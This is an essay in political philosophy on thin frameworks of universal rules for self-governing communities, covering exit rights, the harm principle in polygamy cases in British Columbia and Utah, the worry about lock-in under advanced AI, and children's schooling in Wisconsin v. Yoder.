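# Harms that cross community boundaries and how many universal rules a pluralist order needs

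## Thin frameworks for many communities, and how their rules multiply

A thin framework is a small set of universal rules under which communities with different values govern themselves. A community may be a village, a sect, a state or a digital society, and some central authority enforces the universal rules on all of them. Libertarians, defenders of cultural minorities and, more recently, writers on advanced artificial intelligence have proposed such frameworks for much the same reason. People disagree deeply about how to live, and a thin framework lets them live by their own values without first settling that disagreement.

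Supporters of a thin framework keep facing hard cases that seem to require one more rule. Smoke drifts over a border, a community beats its children, or its elders refuse to let a member leave. Each time, supporters must either put up with the result or add to the common rules. Here, "thickening" means the growth in common rules that follows.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave an unusually clear example of a thin framework in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a weakness in John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that only the prevention of harm to others justifies coercion. If harm means only violence and theft, the law cannot restrict a tobacco billboard even if it leads more people to smoke. If harm includes indirect damage to society, every faction can call whatever it dislikes a harm,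 and the old disputes over how other people live start again. Alexander proposes letting each community decide for itself how broadly to define harm.

In one thought experiment, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives settle an island that allows only wholesome films. Followers of Ayn Rand settle one with no business regulation, and some dieters start one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Most islands have a charter, and only people who agree with it are supposed to move there.

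### From a ban on war to a tax on leaving

The wizard's first rule is that communities may not make war on each other. He could strike down aggressors himself, but he prefers to set up a united government, UniGov, with an army whose only job is to stop invasions. Every community contributes to this army.

UniGov soon has to handle spillovers too, meaning the effects of one community's conduct on outsiders who did not agree to it. For example, some communities emit carbon, the climate warms, and other communities face destruction. UniGov orders the emitters to stop and sends the army if they refuse. Carbon is an easy case because the damage is physical and large, but somebody at the centre still has to measure emissions and decide how much is too much, and Alexander does not say who. The dispute between strict and loose readings of harm, which the islands were supposed to make unnecessary,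 can resume between islands.

The next rule covers unwanted media. Every community decides how much contact with outside information it wants. If a community wants to avoid films that objectify women, no other community may broadcast such films to it, and nobody may bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without modern technology. To enforce this, UniGov needs power over senders and traders who have broken no law of their own island.

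Alexander thinks UniGov's most important task concerns children, who never signed a charter. He imagines a girl born to the founders of a conservative Christian island who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. At a minimum, UniGov must give her an exit right, an enforceable freedom to leave. She can ask for a ticket at a UniGov embassy and fly out free the next day. If anyone on the island uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields. Alexander concedes that this is far from enough, because an abused child may not know that she can escape, or may believe that wanting to is wicked. UniGov therefore imposes strict laws on child-rearing, and every child takes a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to ask to leave. The class is hard to reconcile with the media rule that nobody can force a community to accept more outside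 information than it wants. UniGov must also decide what a "non-brainwashed" view of the world contains in order to write the syllabus.

The last addition in the sequence deals with tax. Parents move to an island that funds excellent schools through heavy taxes, then move back to a lower-tax island when their children have grown up. Islands can turn away obvious free-riders at the border, but they cannot make people stay and pay. UniGov therefore charges the leavers higher taxes in their new home. The money might go to the old community, or to UniGov itself, since it would be ugly to make the lesbian exile subsidise the island that oppressed her. Collecting the tax requires residence records, some way of telling malicious moves from innocent ones, and a tax collector with authority on every island. It also means that some people must pay to leave, when UniGov had just made leaving free.

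Later, while discussing racial separatists, Alexander adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones. Yet Slate Star Codex describes UniGov as doing "very very little" and calls it the perfect night-watchman state, except for the children and the taxes. These exceptions are large, since a government that sends a teacher to every child and has a claim on the income of former residents does much more than a night-watchman state would.

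The story is useful because nobody in it wants power. The wizard is reluctant, the citizens are patriotic, and each addition is a reasonable response to a real problem. This also limits the story as evidence, because Alexander is working out the logic of a position. He assumes a benevolent government from the start and describes no checks on it, so the story doesn't show how an actual central authority would behave.

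### What the right to leave is supposed to do

Alexander notes that the American philosopher Robert Nozick had proposed something similar. Nozick's version, which takes up the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), begins with an even stranger thought experiment.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can imagine any world to live in, with any inhabitants. Each inhabitant can stay or leave for another world they imagine, whose inhabitants have the same power. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would last. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an "association", and one that some may not leave an "east-berlin".

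In this setting the freedom to leave does a surprising amount of work. Suppose you imagine yourself as absolute monarch. Your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they go there. The point generalises. If an association *A* is stable, it contains no smaller group *S* whose members would all be better off in an association made up of *S* alone, because such a group would secede. (Game theorists study a close relative of this condition under the name of the core.) The same reasoning fixes the terms on which a group takes in a newcomer. The members admit someone only if

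U(admitting the newcomer) ≥ U(excluding the newcomer),

where U is the value of each outcome to the existing members. They will not give up more than they gain. But if one association offers much less than it gains, another can offer a little more, and the bidding continues until the newcomer receives roughly what their presence is worth to the others. Economists describe wages in a competitive labour market in the same way. Exploitation disappears without any rule against it, provided that leaving costs nothing and that nobody has rigged what the inhabitants want. Nozick has to add a special restriction so that you cannot imagine people who long to be your slaves.

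The real-world counterpart is what Nozick calls the framework, which consists of many communities that people may found, join if the members admit them, and leave. Communities can ban books, regulate sex or refuse to let anyone opt out of communal sharing, since people may agree to restrictions that a state could not rightly impose on them. Nozick argues that the framework would be needed even if one kind of society were best for everyone, because human beings are too complicated for anyone to design that society by reasoning alone. It would have to emerge from a filtering process in which people try out many communities and abandon or alter the ones they find defective.

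Nozick gives the central authority a short list of tasks. It stops communities from invading one another or seizing people and assets, settles disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforces the individual's right to leave.

Nozick sees that the last task could lengthen the list. Suppose a community paid for a member's training on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills at home. Nozick asks whether the member may leave anyway, whether he may abandon his family obligations or leave after committing an offence for which the community wants to punish him, and what he may take with him. Children are a harder case. Somebody must make sure they know what alternatives exist, but their community may think it vital that they not hear about the place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Nozick answers none of these questions. He expects the principles to be complicated,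 says that nobody can settle the nature of the framework finally now, and has nothing special to add on how to control an authority strong enough to do the job. He would leave room to improve the authority's form but would require the framework to stay voluntary, a principle he follows as far as letting people sell themselves into slavery.

UniGov's compulsory class for children and its tax on people who leave address two questions that Nozick left open. Nozick's trained member resembles Alexander's departing parents, except that the trained member made an explicit promise. Nozick is stricter than Alexander about adults, ruling out compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people joining new communities because he considers them paternalistic.

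### When leaving is costly

All of this depends on people being able to leave. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader examines two differences between Nozick's model and the actual world that Nozick himself had listed.

One gap between the model and real communities is the burden of moving. In the model, people can move to a new world just by imagining it, so those who stay must prefer to stay. Real people may stay in a community they dislike because leaving would be too great a burden. The other gap is that imagined worlds are isolated while real communities affect each other, which makes coercion possible. A community may hold together because somebody forces its members to remain. In either case, the fact that nobody leaves is no longer good evidence that the members are content. Bader concludes that stability counts in a community's favour only where there is no coercion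 and leaving is no burden.

I would expect a defender of the minimal state to accept the part about coercion and resist the part about costs.

Bader's argument makes it hard to limit the central authority to stopping coercion. If the authority should stop coercion because coerced stability is no sign of a good community, it has the same reason to act on anything else that keeps people in communities they would rather leave. Bader lists transaction costs, failures of coordination, mistaken beliefs about which alternatives would survive, and weakness of will. A state that does more than the minimum, for example by making it cheaper to move, might bring people closer to the communities they want. Bader treats this as an empirical question, and allows that in some circumstances a state that does less than the minimum could do better. Still, this argument for a thicker framework draws on the framework's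 own purpose and needs no outside moral premise.

A worse problem with the stability test is that a community could pass it by killing everyone who wanted to leave, or by brainwashing them until they wanted to stay. Nozick's theory of individual rights, elsewhere in the book, forbids the killing, but Bader points out that the argument about utopia cannot justify that prohibition. The two parts of the book also conflict on whether members may leave. Under the theory of rights, a community may hold a member to a contract to remain, but the argument about utopia implies that a member who has come to prefer another community should be free to go despite the contract.

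Alexander has doubts about how easily people could leave a community under his own scheme. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws by renting a room and driving there, but few do so for political reasons. He attributes this to property, friends, family and jobs. The evidence is impressionistic, and migration would also be low if most people were fairly content, but it fits Bader's worry.

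Nozick worries about people who have settled in a community that then changes. Telling them to leave if they don't like it is a weaker reply than telling a newcomer not to join. His remedy is a contract, made on entry, under which the community compensates members if it departs from an agreed structure, and they could use the money to move. That may work for adults with some bargaining power, but people born in the community never had a chance to negotiate terms before joining.

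### Leaving communities alone

Another response is to add no further rules. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the Malaysian-born political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities. Groups get no subsidies or special rights to help them survive, and in return nobody may force them to become liberal. Andrew Norton, in his review of the book for Policy, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), points out that this view is unusual because most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary, while Kukathas considers them sufficient. Norton recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan who knows little of the world beyond his locality but has friends, family, skills and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that such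 a man may have an interest in keeping his view of the world safe from challenge.

One objection is that the islands could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas quotes. The feminist political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued this in detail, and Kukathas (2001) sets out her case at full strength in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*. If outsiders leave a group alone, the men who dominate it stay in charge. Women who have learned from birth to think themselves inferior may acquiesce, but their acquiescence is weak evidence that the group's practices are legitimate. Families can also push a daughter into marriage in ways that make it very hard for her to appeal to any law. Kukathas asks whether his theory tolerates such differences in power and answers "inescapably yes".

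Kukathas defends his position by arguing that an authority strong enough to correct the balance of power inside groups would be worth capturing, and that the elites who dominate a group are better placed to capture it than the people they dominate. He would therefore rather keep power dispersed. His main example is Australia, where a series of mostly well-intentioned governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and had them raised in white foster homes. The removals began to end only in the 1970s, after causing great suffering to the children and their parents.

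Norton replies that a history of failed intervention is a reason for caution but does not show that intervention is never justified. That seems right. The Australian officials had a mandate to remake a culture, and their record is strong evidence against mandates of that kind but much weaker evidence against a rule that a sick child must see a doctor. Norton would add a minimum standard of treatment that every community must meet: medical care for children whose parents refuse it. He also wants everyone educated, and some alternative means of support for those who leave, so that exit is a real option.

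Kukathas also keeps some central power. He accepts that courts may annul a forced marriage on appeal, because the bride acted under duress, and he does not let culture excuse crimes, torts or breaches of contract. How thin his order is therefore depends on what the courts count as duress or as a crime. In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, he follows the principle to complete toleration and holds that stopping anywhere short of it has "no particular theoretical warrant". He concedes there that no political regime is morally neutral, and that the fully tolerant world he describes would have no political regime.

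### Advanced AI and rules that last

The idea has returned in writing about advanced AI because some authors expect the technology to force decisions about the long-term organisation of society while people still disagree about what a good future would be. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word viatopia for a society that is well placed to reach a very good future without having first settled what that future is. Liberal pluralist visions of the future similarly imagine many communities, some perhaps digital, living by their own values under a few common rules. Nozick's argument for filters over blueprints applies here too. If nobody knows which society is best, it makes sense to keep many experiments going and to let people abandon the failures.

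AI changes how long a mistake might last. Lock-in means fixing rules or values so firmly that later generations cannot practically change them. Nozick assumed that new generations would keep reopening the question. He remarked that even if every living person contracted out of the voluntary framework, it would operate again once others came of age. Governments so far have depended on people who die, retire or refuse orders. An authority that used AI systems as its officials and soldiers might not depend on such people, since its operators could copy the same software indefinitely. Nobody has tested how long such an arrangement would last, but the possibility alone alters the argument about floors.

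If the founders lock in a framework with no rule protecting children, communities that abuse their children could go on doing so for as long as the framework lasts, and outsiders would have no lawful way to stop them. If the founders instead lock in a universal rule that mistakenly bans a harmless way of life, the ban would apply in every community at once, and people would have nowhere to show that this way of life was harmless. On Bader's analysis, any restriction on what communities may be like shuts out the people whose ideal community would break it. Later legislators could repair either error in an ordinary federation but not under lock-in, so leaving a rule out is no longer the obviously cautious choice.

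### More rules, easier triggers, stronger enforcement

The number of rules in a framework is a poor measure of how thick it is, because a framework can thicken without adding rules. New rules are the most visible kind of growth, as when UniGov adds a ban on unwanted broadcasts to its ban on war.

Even the exit right alone can expand without any change in its wording, because the trigger can change, meaning the conduct or evidence that permits the central authority to step in. The authority might act only when guards physically stop a member at the border, on a credible report of threats, or, as UniGov does, on the slightest coercion. Enforcement can grow separately. The authority might pay for a ticket, send officers to escort the member out, station inspectors in the community permanently, or destroy the city. UniGov's threat to burn the city is meant to protect a child who wants to leave,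 but it endangers the other children who live there.

Triggers and enforcement also affect each other. Anyone can see a guard at a gate, but to detect pressure within a family, the authority usually needs an official inside the community or a member willing to inform. An easier trigger therefore tends to require stronger powers of inspection. This is why two people can agree that the right to leave is essential but imagine very different governments. Kukathas's courts annul a marriage when the bride appeals to them, while Alexander's UniGov sends a teacher to every child on every island in case any of them wants to leave.

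## Polygamy and the dispute over what counts as harm

A rule against harm cannot be applied until someone defines harm, and the definition determines how far a central authority may intervene in a community. Polygamy is a useful test because people have argued about it for more than 150 years, and governments that said they were concerned about its victims have changed their laws in opposite directions.

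### Mill on a distant community

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill discussed the Mormons, who had moved to a remote desert in the American West after a mob killed their founder. Many people in Britain openly said it would be right to send an expedition against them, chiefly because they practised polygamy. One writer proposed a "civilizade", a crusade on behalf of civilisation.

Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy. He thought it violated the principle of liberty because it bound the women and released the men from equal obligations towards them. But he also thought that Mormon wives had entered their marriages as voluntarily as other wives did. Custom taught women everywhere that they had to marry, so many would understandably rather share a husband than have none. The Mormons had left the countries that rejected their doctrines, and they did not ask those countries to recognise their marriages.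 Mill therefore held that other nations should leave them alone, as long as they attacked nobody and gave dissatisfied members "perfect freedom of departure". He also assumed that the women had not asked outsiders for help. He accepted that opponents could send missionaries.

On these terms, a central authority could step in after an invasion, a blocked exit or a plea for rescue without judging whether polygamous marriages were good. But relying on pleas is difficult because outsiders can infer little from a woman's silence if custom has taught her that she must marry, as Okin argued about women in other male-dominated groups. Mill did not always treat consent as final. Elsewhere in the book, he refused to let people sell themselves into slavery. He also limited his principle to adults, but he wrote nothing in this passage about the daughters who would grow up in the desert.

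Mill had a rule for complaints about indirect harm. Society may act against definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public, but it should put up with injuries that are "merely contingent". Nobody should go to prison simply for being drunk, but a policeman who is drunk on duty deserves punishment. Mill applied the rule to a temperance society whose secretary claimed that the liquor trade invaded his "social rights" by causing disorder and creating misery that his taxes had to support. Mill replied that this reasoning would give everyone a right to perfect behavior from everyone else.

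### A court weighs the harms

In 2009 the government of British Columbia asked the province's Supreme Court whether Canada's criminal ban on polygamy was compatible with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban, which dates from 1890, carries up to five years in prison and applies whether or not the law recognises the marriage. The province is home to Bountiful, a well-known polygamous community of fundamentalist Mormons.

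The province's attorney general accepted that the ban would fall if polygamy did no harm, so the hearing largely examined whether the practice was harmful. Lawyers filed more than 90 affidavits and expert reports, along with several hundred articles and books, and questioned about 22 of the witnesses in court. Some witnesses still lived in polygamous families and spoke well of them. The court also appointed a publicly funded lawyer to argue against the ban.

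Chief Justice Robert Bauman of the Supreme Court of British Columbia found in *Reference re: Section 293 of the Criminal Code of Canada* (2011) that women in polygamous marriages suffer more domestic violence, sexual abuse and depression than other wives, and are more likely to die in childbirth. Their children die in infancy more often, even after researchers control for economic status, and do worse at school. Girls often marry early, to much older men.

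Other harms arise because when some men have several wives, other men have none. Polygamous communities keep enough brides for their elders by pushing out young men, who leave with little schooling. Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human societies, testified that a pool of unmarried men raises crime, and that competition for wives lowers the age of brides and leads men to control women more closely. Under a thin framework, crimes that expelled men commit elsewhere would be a spillover, which even a very small central authority might have to address.

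The main dispute was about what caused the harms. The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect with members in Bountiful, blamed features of its own communities, such as a prophet who could assign wives, isolation from outsiders and the expulsion of dissenters. The court-appointed lawyer cited a dissent by Utah's chief justice, Christine Durham, who had found no evidence that polygamy caused, or was even strongly correlated with, crimes such as incest and sexual assault. In its written argument, the BCCLA (2011), a civil liberties group in the province, called the supposed harms to society at large specious and argued that the ban made polygamous groups more insular.

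Bauman thought the evidence of harm overwhelming, but he did not have to resolve every conflict in it. Under earlier Supreme Court of Canada decisions on marijuana and child pornography, Parliament may criminalise conduct on a "reasoned apprehension of harm". The harm must be more than trivial, but the government need not prove it scientifically. Bauman concluded that he did not have to apply even the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. Such a low standard may suit a national parliament, which can reverse its decision after the next election, but a central authority that used it could forbid many ways of life on the basis of contested social science.

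Bauman upheld the ban, except where it would criminalise 12- to 17-year-olds who marry into polygamy. West Coast LEAF's *Polygamy Reference [2010]* describes how the organisation, which campaigns for women's equality, asked the court to read the ban as covering only polygamy that exploits or abuses women and children. Bauman declined, holding that prosecutors need not show that a marriage involved a minor, exploitation or undue influence. He accepted that the ban encourages some believers to isolate themselves, but judged its benefits far greater.

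Bauman's list of harms included harm to "the institution of monogamous marriage", and he held that for the purpose of protecting that institution there could be no such thing as good polygamy. This harm differs from the others on his list because the practice itself is the injury, so no improvement in the lives of polygamous wives could answer the charge.

### Utah reduces the penalty

Utah's legislators heard similar stories but reduced the penalty for bigamy. Until 2020 it was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and Utah's definition covered people who merely purported to marry and lived together. The Utah State Legislature's *Bigamy Amendments* (2020) reduced it to an infraction, comparable to a traffic ticket, with a maximum fine that Route Fifty's *Utah Would Decriminalize Polygamy Under Bill Moving Through Legislature* (2020) put at $750. Inducing bigamy by fraud, threats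 or coercion is still a felony. A more serious felony applies to people who live in a bigamous union and commit certain other crimes to further it, including child abuse, sexual offences and criminal failure to support a family.

According to KSL's *Utah Senate unanimously backs bill to lower penalty for bigamy*, the sponsor, state senator Deidre Henderson, said the change put a long-standing policy into law, because prosecutors already left law-abiding polygamous adults alone. She also argued that the old law had protected abusers. The Independent reported that a county attorney told her Warren Jeffs, a sect leader convicted of sexually assaulting children, had "weaponized" the law to keep his followers afraid and isolated. A wife who reported a beating would also reveal that she was committing a felony. The new law therefore gives people a defence if the police discover their bigamy through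 their efforts to protect someone else.

Opponents expected the opposite result. "You're basically giving men more rights to abuse their partners," a former plural wife testified at a hearing (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2020). Tonia Tewell, who runs a charity for people leaving polygamous communities, had also lobbied against the bill. Five years later, she reported that the number of people needing the charity's help had risen by 273 percent, and warned that Utah had become a safe place for polygamists to expand criminal enterprises (East Idaho News, *Utah sees over 270% increase in individuals leaving polygamous communities, advocates say*). But requests for help should also rise if Henderson is right, since victims who no longer fear a felony charge should come forward more often. Without an independent measure of how much abuse occurs, we can't tell from this figure which account is correct.

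Prosecutors can punish abuse in polygamous groups without relying on a polygamy charge. In August 2026 an Arizona judge sentenced the sect leader Samuel Bateman to 24 years for child abuse, according to the Associated Press' *Polygamous leader Samuel Bateman gets 24-year sentence for hauling girls in trailer* (2026). He was already serving 50 years for federal crimes involving sex with children. The case began with a traffic stop that happened to reveal three girls, aged 11 to 14, in a trailer. Chance discoveries like this are a much less reliable way to detect abuse than witnesses who feel able to call the police.

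### Harm, offence and distress

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm, for the purposes of the harm principle, as a wrongful setback to somebody's interests. This definition requires both a wrong and a setback. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him. A trespasser who walks across a field and leaves no trace wrongs the owner but may set back few or none of her interests.

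Under Feinberg's definition, consent usually removes the wrong that makes a setback a harm. An adult who freely joins a polygamous marriage and ends up poorer or unhappier has therefore suffered a setback but not a harm, while a 13-year-old girl in the same household has been harmed because she could not validly consent. The British Columbia statistics mostly measured setbacks. Determining how many of these were harms would require knowing how many of the wives had a real choice.

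Feinberg distinguished harm from offence, by which he meant unpleasant states such as disgust, shame and embarrassment. He allowed the law to restrict seriously offensive conduct, but only after weighing how intense the offence is, how easily people can avoid it, and how much the conduct matters to those who do it. He did not think that distress from merely knowing about private conduct, however deep, gave the law a reason to punish it, because the conduct does not wrong the people it upsets.

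This last category was at the centre of a British dispute. In 1957 the Wolfenden Committee recommended that Parliament decriminalise private homosexual acts between consenting men. In a 1959 lecture, the judge Patrick Devlin objected that a shared morality holds a society together, and that a society may therefore defend its morality by law, just as it defends its government against subversion. He took the feelings of an ordinary person on a jury, including disgust, as evidence of what that morality forbids.

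The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that private sexual conduct makes societies collapse. Devlin could avoid this objection by defining a society as identical with its current morals, but then any moral change would count as destroying it. Hart also rejected a right to be protected from distress at what others do in private, because punishing people for causing such distress would leave them free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

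Hart also discussed bigamy, noting that in many places a married man could live with another woman without committing a crime, yet became a criminal if he went through a wedding ceremony with her. Hart suggested that the best defence of such a law is that it treats the bigamist as a nuisance, because the public ceremony offends people who hold marriage sacred. Canada's law also bans unions that believers celebrate privately among themselves, which this defence would not justify. Cane complains in *Taking Law Seriously* that the Hart–Devlin debate concentrated too heavily on criminal law and sexual offences. The dispute is wider for a thin framework, because Devlin's argument would let a central authority defend a common morality against any community that departed from it. Bauman's concern for monogamous marriage as an institution resembles Devlin's position, although Bauman classed the damage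 as harm.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick made Mill's point about people thousands of miles from Utah, but with the emphasis on rights. He wrote that people in a small community cannot avoid coming face to face with conduct that offends them, which helps to explain why the community may regulate it. In a whole nation, they need not meet the nonconformists at all. Knowing that nonconformists exist may make someone very unhappy, but Nozick denied that this harms them or violates their rights.

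### Two readers and one book

The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the problem can arise even without an intolerant majority. His paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* concerns two people, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. There are three possible outcomes: the prude reads the book (*x*), the lewd person reads it (*y*), or nobody does (*z*).

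| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | *z*: nobody reads | *x*: prude reads | *y*: lewd person reads |
| Lewd person | *x*: prude reads | *y*: lewd person reads | *z*: nobody reads |

The prude would rather suffer through the book than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would enjoy the book but would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more.

Suppose that society follows two modest rules. Each person decides whether he himself reads the book when nothing else is at stake, and if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society prefers it too. The prude's control over his own reading makes *z* better than *x*. The lewd person's control over his makes *y* better than *z*. But both of them prefer *x* to *y*. Writing ≻ for "is socially better than", the result is

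x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x,

which is a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, one of the rules makes another outcome better. No majority has outvoted anybody here. The conflict is between a very small amount of personal liberty and a unanimous preference.

The conflict arises because each reader has preferences about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, the prude would accept either *y* or *z*, the lewd person would want *y*, and society could choose *y*. Nozick reached the same outcome by treating rights as limits on what society may choose, so that each reader first decides whether to read the book himself. But both readers still prefer *x* to *y*. They could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd person abstains, though somebody would then have to check what each of them reads in private.

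A central authority faces the same choice when one community has strong feelings about marriage in another. Counting those feelings can take away a community's control over its own affairs, but ignoring them can leave every community with an outcome it likes less than another available one. Supporters of a thin framework have good reason to ignore them, but somebody must still decide which objections are meddling. A person who is disgusted by distant polygamists is meddling in Sen's sense, while a person who expects to be robbed by the young men they expel has a stake of her own. The two are hard to separate because almost anyone can restate disgust as an expectation of harm.

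### When every side pleads harm

The American legal scholar Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argued that this restatement had already become routine. In November 1998, 14 Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their bars and liquor shops, and by the following year more than 15 percent of the city had voted to go dry. Temperance campaigners in Mill's day had combined arguments about harm with arguments about moral development, but Chicago's mayor, Richard Daley, spoke of home values, children and the elderly, and denied that he wanted prohibition. Harcourt found the same shift in campaigns against pornography, loitering and gay bathhouses, and among reformers, who had once called marijuana a victimless crime but now attacked the harms of the war on drugs.

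Harcourt argues that in the 1960s the harm principle worked as a threshold. The state could not ban conduct unless it harmed somebody, which ruled out many laws whose supporters had only a moral objection. Once everybody can plausibly claim harm, every proposal passes the threshold. The harms must then be compared, and the principle contains no method for doing so. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, goes further and wants to retire the principle because he thinks it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage.

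The dispute over polygamy supports much of Harcourt's account. *A pluralist case for the harm principle* still uses bigamy laws as standard examples of moralist legislation, but the Canadian ban survived because government lawyers argued that polygamy causes harm. In The Salt Lake Tribune (2020), Cristina Rosetti defended Utah's lighter penalties as "harm reduction", the phrase Harcourt had traced among drug reformers. Still, the demand for evidence made Canada's government produce witnesses whom its opponents could cross-examine, which an appeal to disgust would not have required.

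Alexander calls the narrow and broad readings of harm the Strict and Loose Principles. On Slate Star Codex, he gives examples of how opposing camps could use the loose one. Some people could ban gay marriage on the theory that it spreads disease, and others could ban private religious schools on the theory that their pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes. Freedom of religion keeps the peace because Catholics and Protestants need not first agree on who is right, but a loose harm principle makes peace depend on settling such questions. The loose reading supports the Canadian ban on plural marriage, while the strict reading would leave such marriages between adults alone.

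The meaning of "harm" may also change over time. In a 2016 paper on what he called concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam traced how researchers in his field had widened the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice over several decades to cover both new kinds of conduct and milder cases. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Later researchers applied the term to adults at work and to messages online, and some relaxed the requirements of repetition and intent.

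Haslam's evidence comes from psychology, and he chose the six concepts himself, so it does not establish that courts or voters have widened their definitions at the same pace. Widening is not always a mistake, since emotional abuse can do lasting damage. But if a framework forbids "abuse" and leaves the definition to experts, the threshold for intervention could fall each decade without anyone voting to change the text.

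### Narrowing the rule again

Feinberg had anticipated part of Harcourt's complaint. He attached maxims to the harm principle to guide lawmakers in applying it. Lawmakers should ignore trivial harms. For the rest, they should weigh how grave a harm would be against how likely it is, and set both against the value of the conduct that creates the risk. Where interests conflict, they should compare how important each is to the people who have it.

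If *N* households practise polygamy and serious abuse occurs in a fraction *p* of them, then abuse occurs in *Np* households. A ban should lower *N*, but it may raise *p* if it drives families into hiding. If the ban halved the number of polygamous households and isolation tripled the rate of abuse, the number of households with abuse would rise by half. Bauman and the Utah legislators disagreed largely about the size of these two effects, and nobody had good figures for either. Feinberg's maxims show which facts a lawmaker needs, and they would count against a ban based only on dislike of the practice. Harcourt answers in a footnote that the maxims do not settle a contest between two serious harms. Feinberg conceded this, writing that the legislator must finally rely on "his own fallible judgment".

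The Canadian philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that anyone who takes Mill's idea of individual sovereignty seriously has to abandon the harm principle. His best-known example is a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and damages nothing, and you never find out. He has still wronged you, because he used what is yours for a purpose you did not choose. Ripstein concludes that the law should protect each person's freedom from interference by others, meaning that nobody may use or damage another person's body or property without permission. A rival shopkeeper who merely makes the world less convenient for you does not interfere with you in this sense.

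This removes many of the claims that worried Harcourt. Plural marriage between willing adults uses nobody without permission. A bachelor who cannot find a wife because richer men have married several is worse off, but he has lost nothing that belonged to him. The institution of monogamy has no body or property that others could invade. Forced marriage, sex with children and locking people in remain forbidden. A central authority could enforce such a rule without expert testimony on how happy wives are on average.

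Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, rejects the exchange, holding that neither harm nor interference with sovereignty gives a valid limit on criminal law, though each contains part of the truth. A framework of many communities faces a more practical difficulty, because Ripstein's test works only after somebody has decided what belongs to whom. The former plural wife who testified in Utah had put her own money towards a house, but a family trust owned it. When she left, she at first received about $60 a month to support four children, because the law had never counted her as a wife. These arrangements could have kept her there without anyone using force. Whether anyone interfered with her freedom depends on the rules for trusts and marriage, and if her community writes those rules, it also decides what she can take with her.

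## Children raised in closed communities

A woman who joins a polygamous sect at 30 has chosen it over other ways of living she has seen, but her daughter, born into the sect, never agreed to join. Both formally have the right to leave, but the daughter can use it only if she knows there is somewhere else to go, believes leaving is permissible, and can support herself there. A small child meets none of these conditions, and the adults who would normally act for her may be the people she needs protection from.

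Political theorists use the term "internal minorities" for people who are vulnerable to other members of their own community. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, counts women, children, gay members, people of lower caste and the poor among them. Children are a special case because their consent as adults later justifies the community's rules, and the community has shaped that consent from birth.

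Kukathas, who relies on the freedom to leave, accepts that people can be free without knowing that leaving is possible. He imagines Fatima, a village wife and mother who has never wanted to live anywhere else, and counts her as free because nobody would stop her from leaving. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, reply with an imagined woman named Meliha, who lives under similar rules but hates them and thinks them unjust. She stays only because she has never learned that other communities exist. Telling her would not be enough, because she might die on the journey, and if she survived she would have none of the skills that people need outside.

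Kukathas says that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's pay, for example, makes it more expensive for her to quit but does nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat reply that Meliha has only miserable prospects outside her community, and that the community's own policies are the reason. The two cases also differ because a pay rise makes staying better, while keeping a girl illiterate makes leaving worse. Either can reduce the number of people who leave, so that number alone doesn't show which has happened.

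### Two years of high school

The best-known court case on the subject was a dispute over roughly two years of schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers in New Glarus, members of Amish and conservative Mennonite churches, withdrew their children after the eighth grade, when Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15 and Vernon Yutzy was 14. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the local school administrator complained, and a county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. Wisconsin's highest court reversed the convictions, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to one.

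The families accepted reading, writing and arithmetic but objected to high school because it would draw teenagers towards competition and worldly success at the age when Amish children learn farm and household work and prepare to decide on baptism. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that their beliefs were sincere and inseparable from their way of life, and that compulsory high school threatened both. According to the Berkley Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, he concluded that the parents already provided an adequate alternative in informal vocational training, and that Wisconsin had not shown that an exemption would damage its interest in universal education. Burger also relied on the Amish record of supporting themselves and obeying the law over many generations, and he warned that few other groups could show as much.

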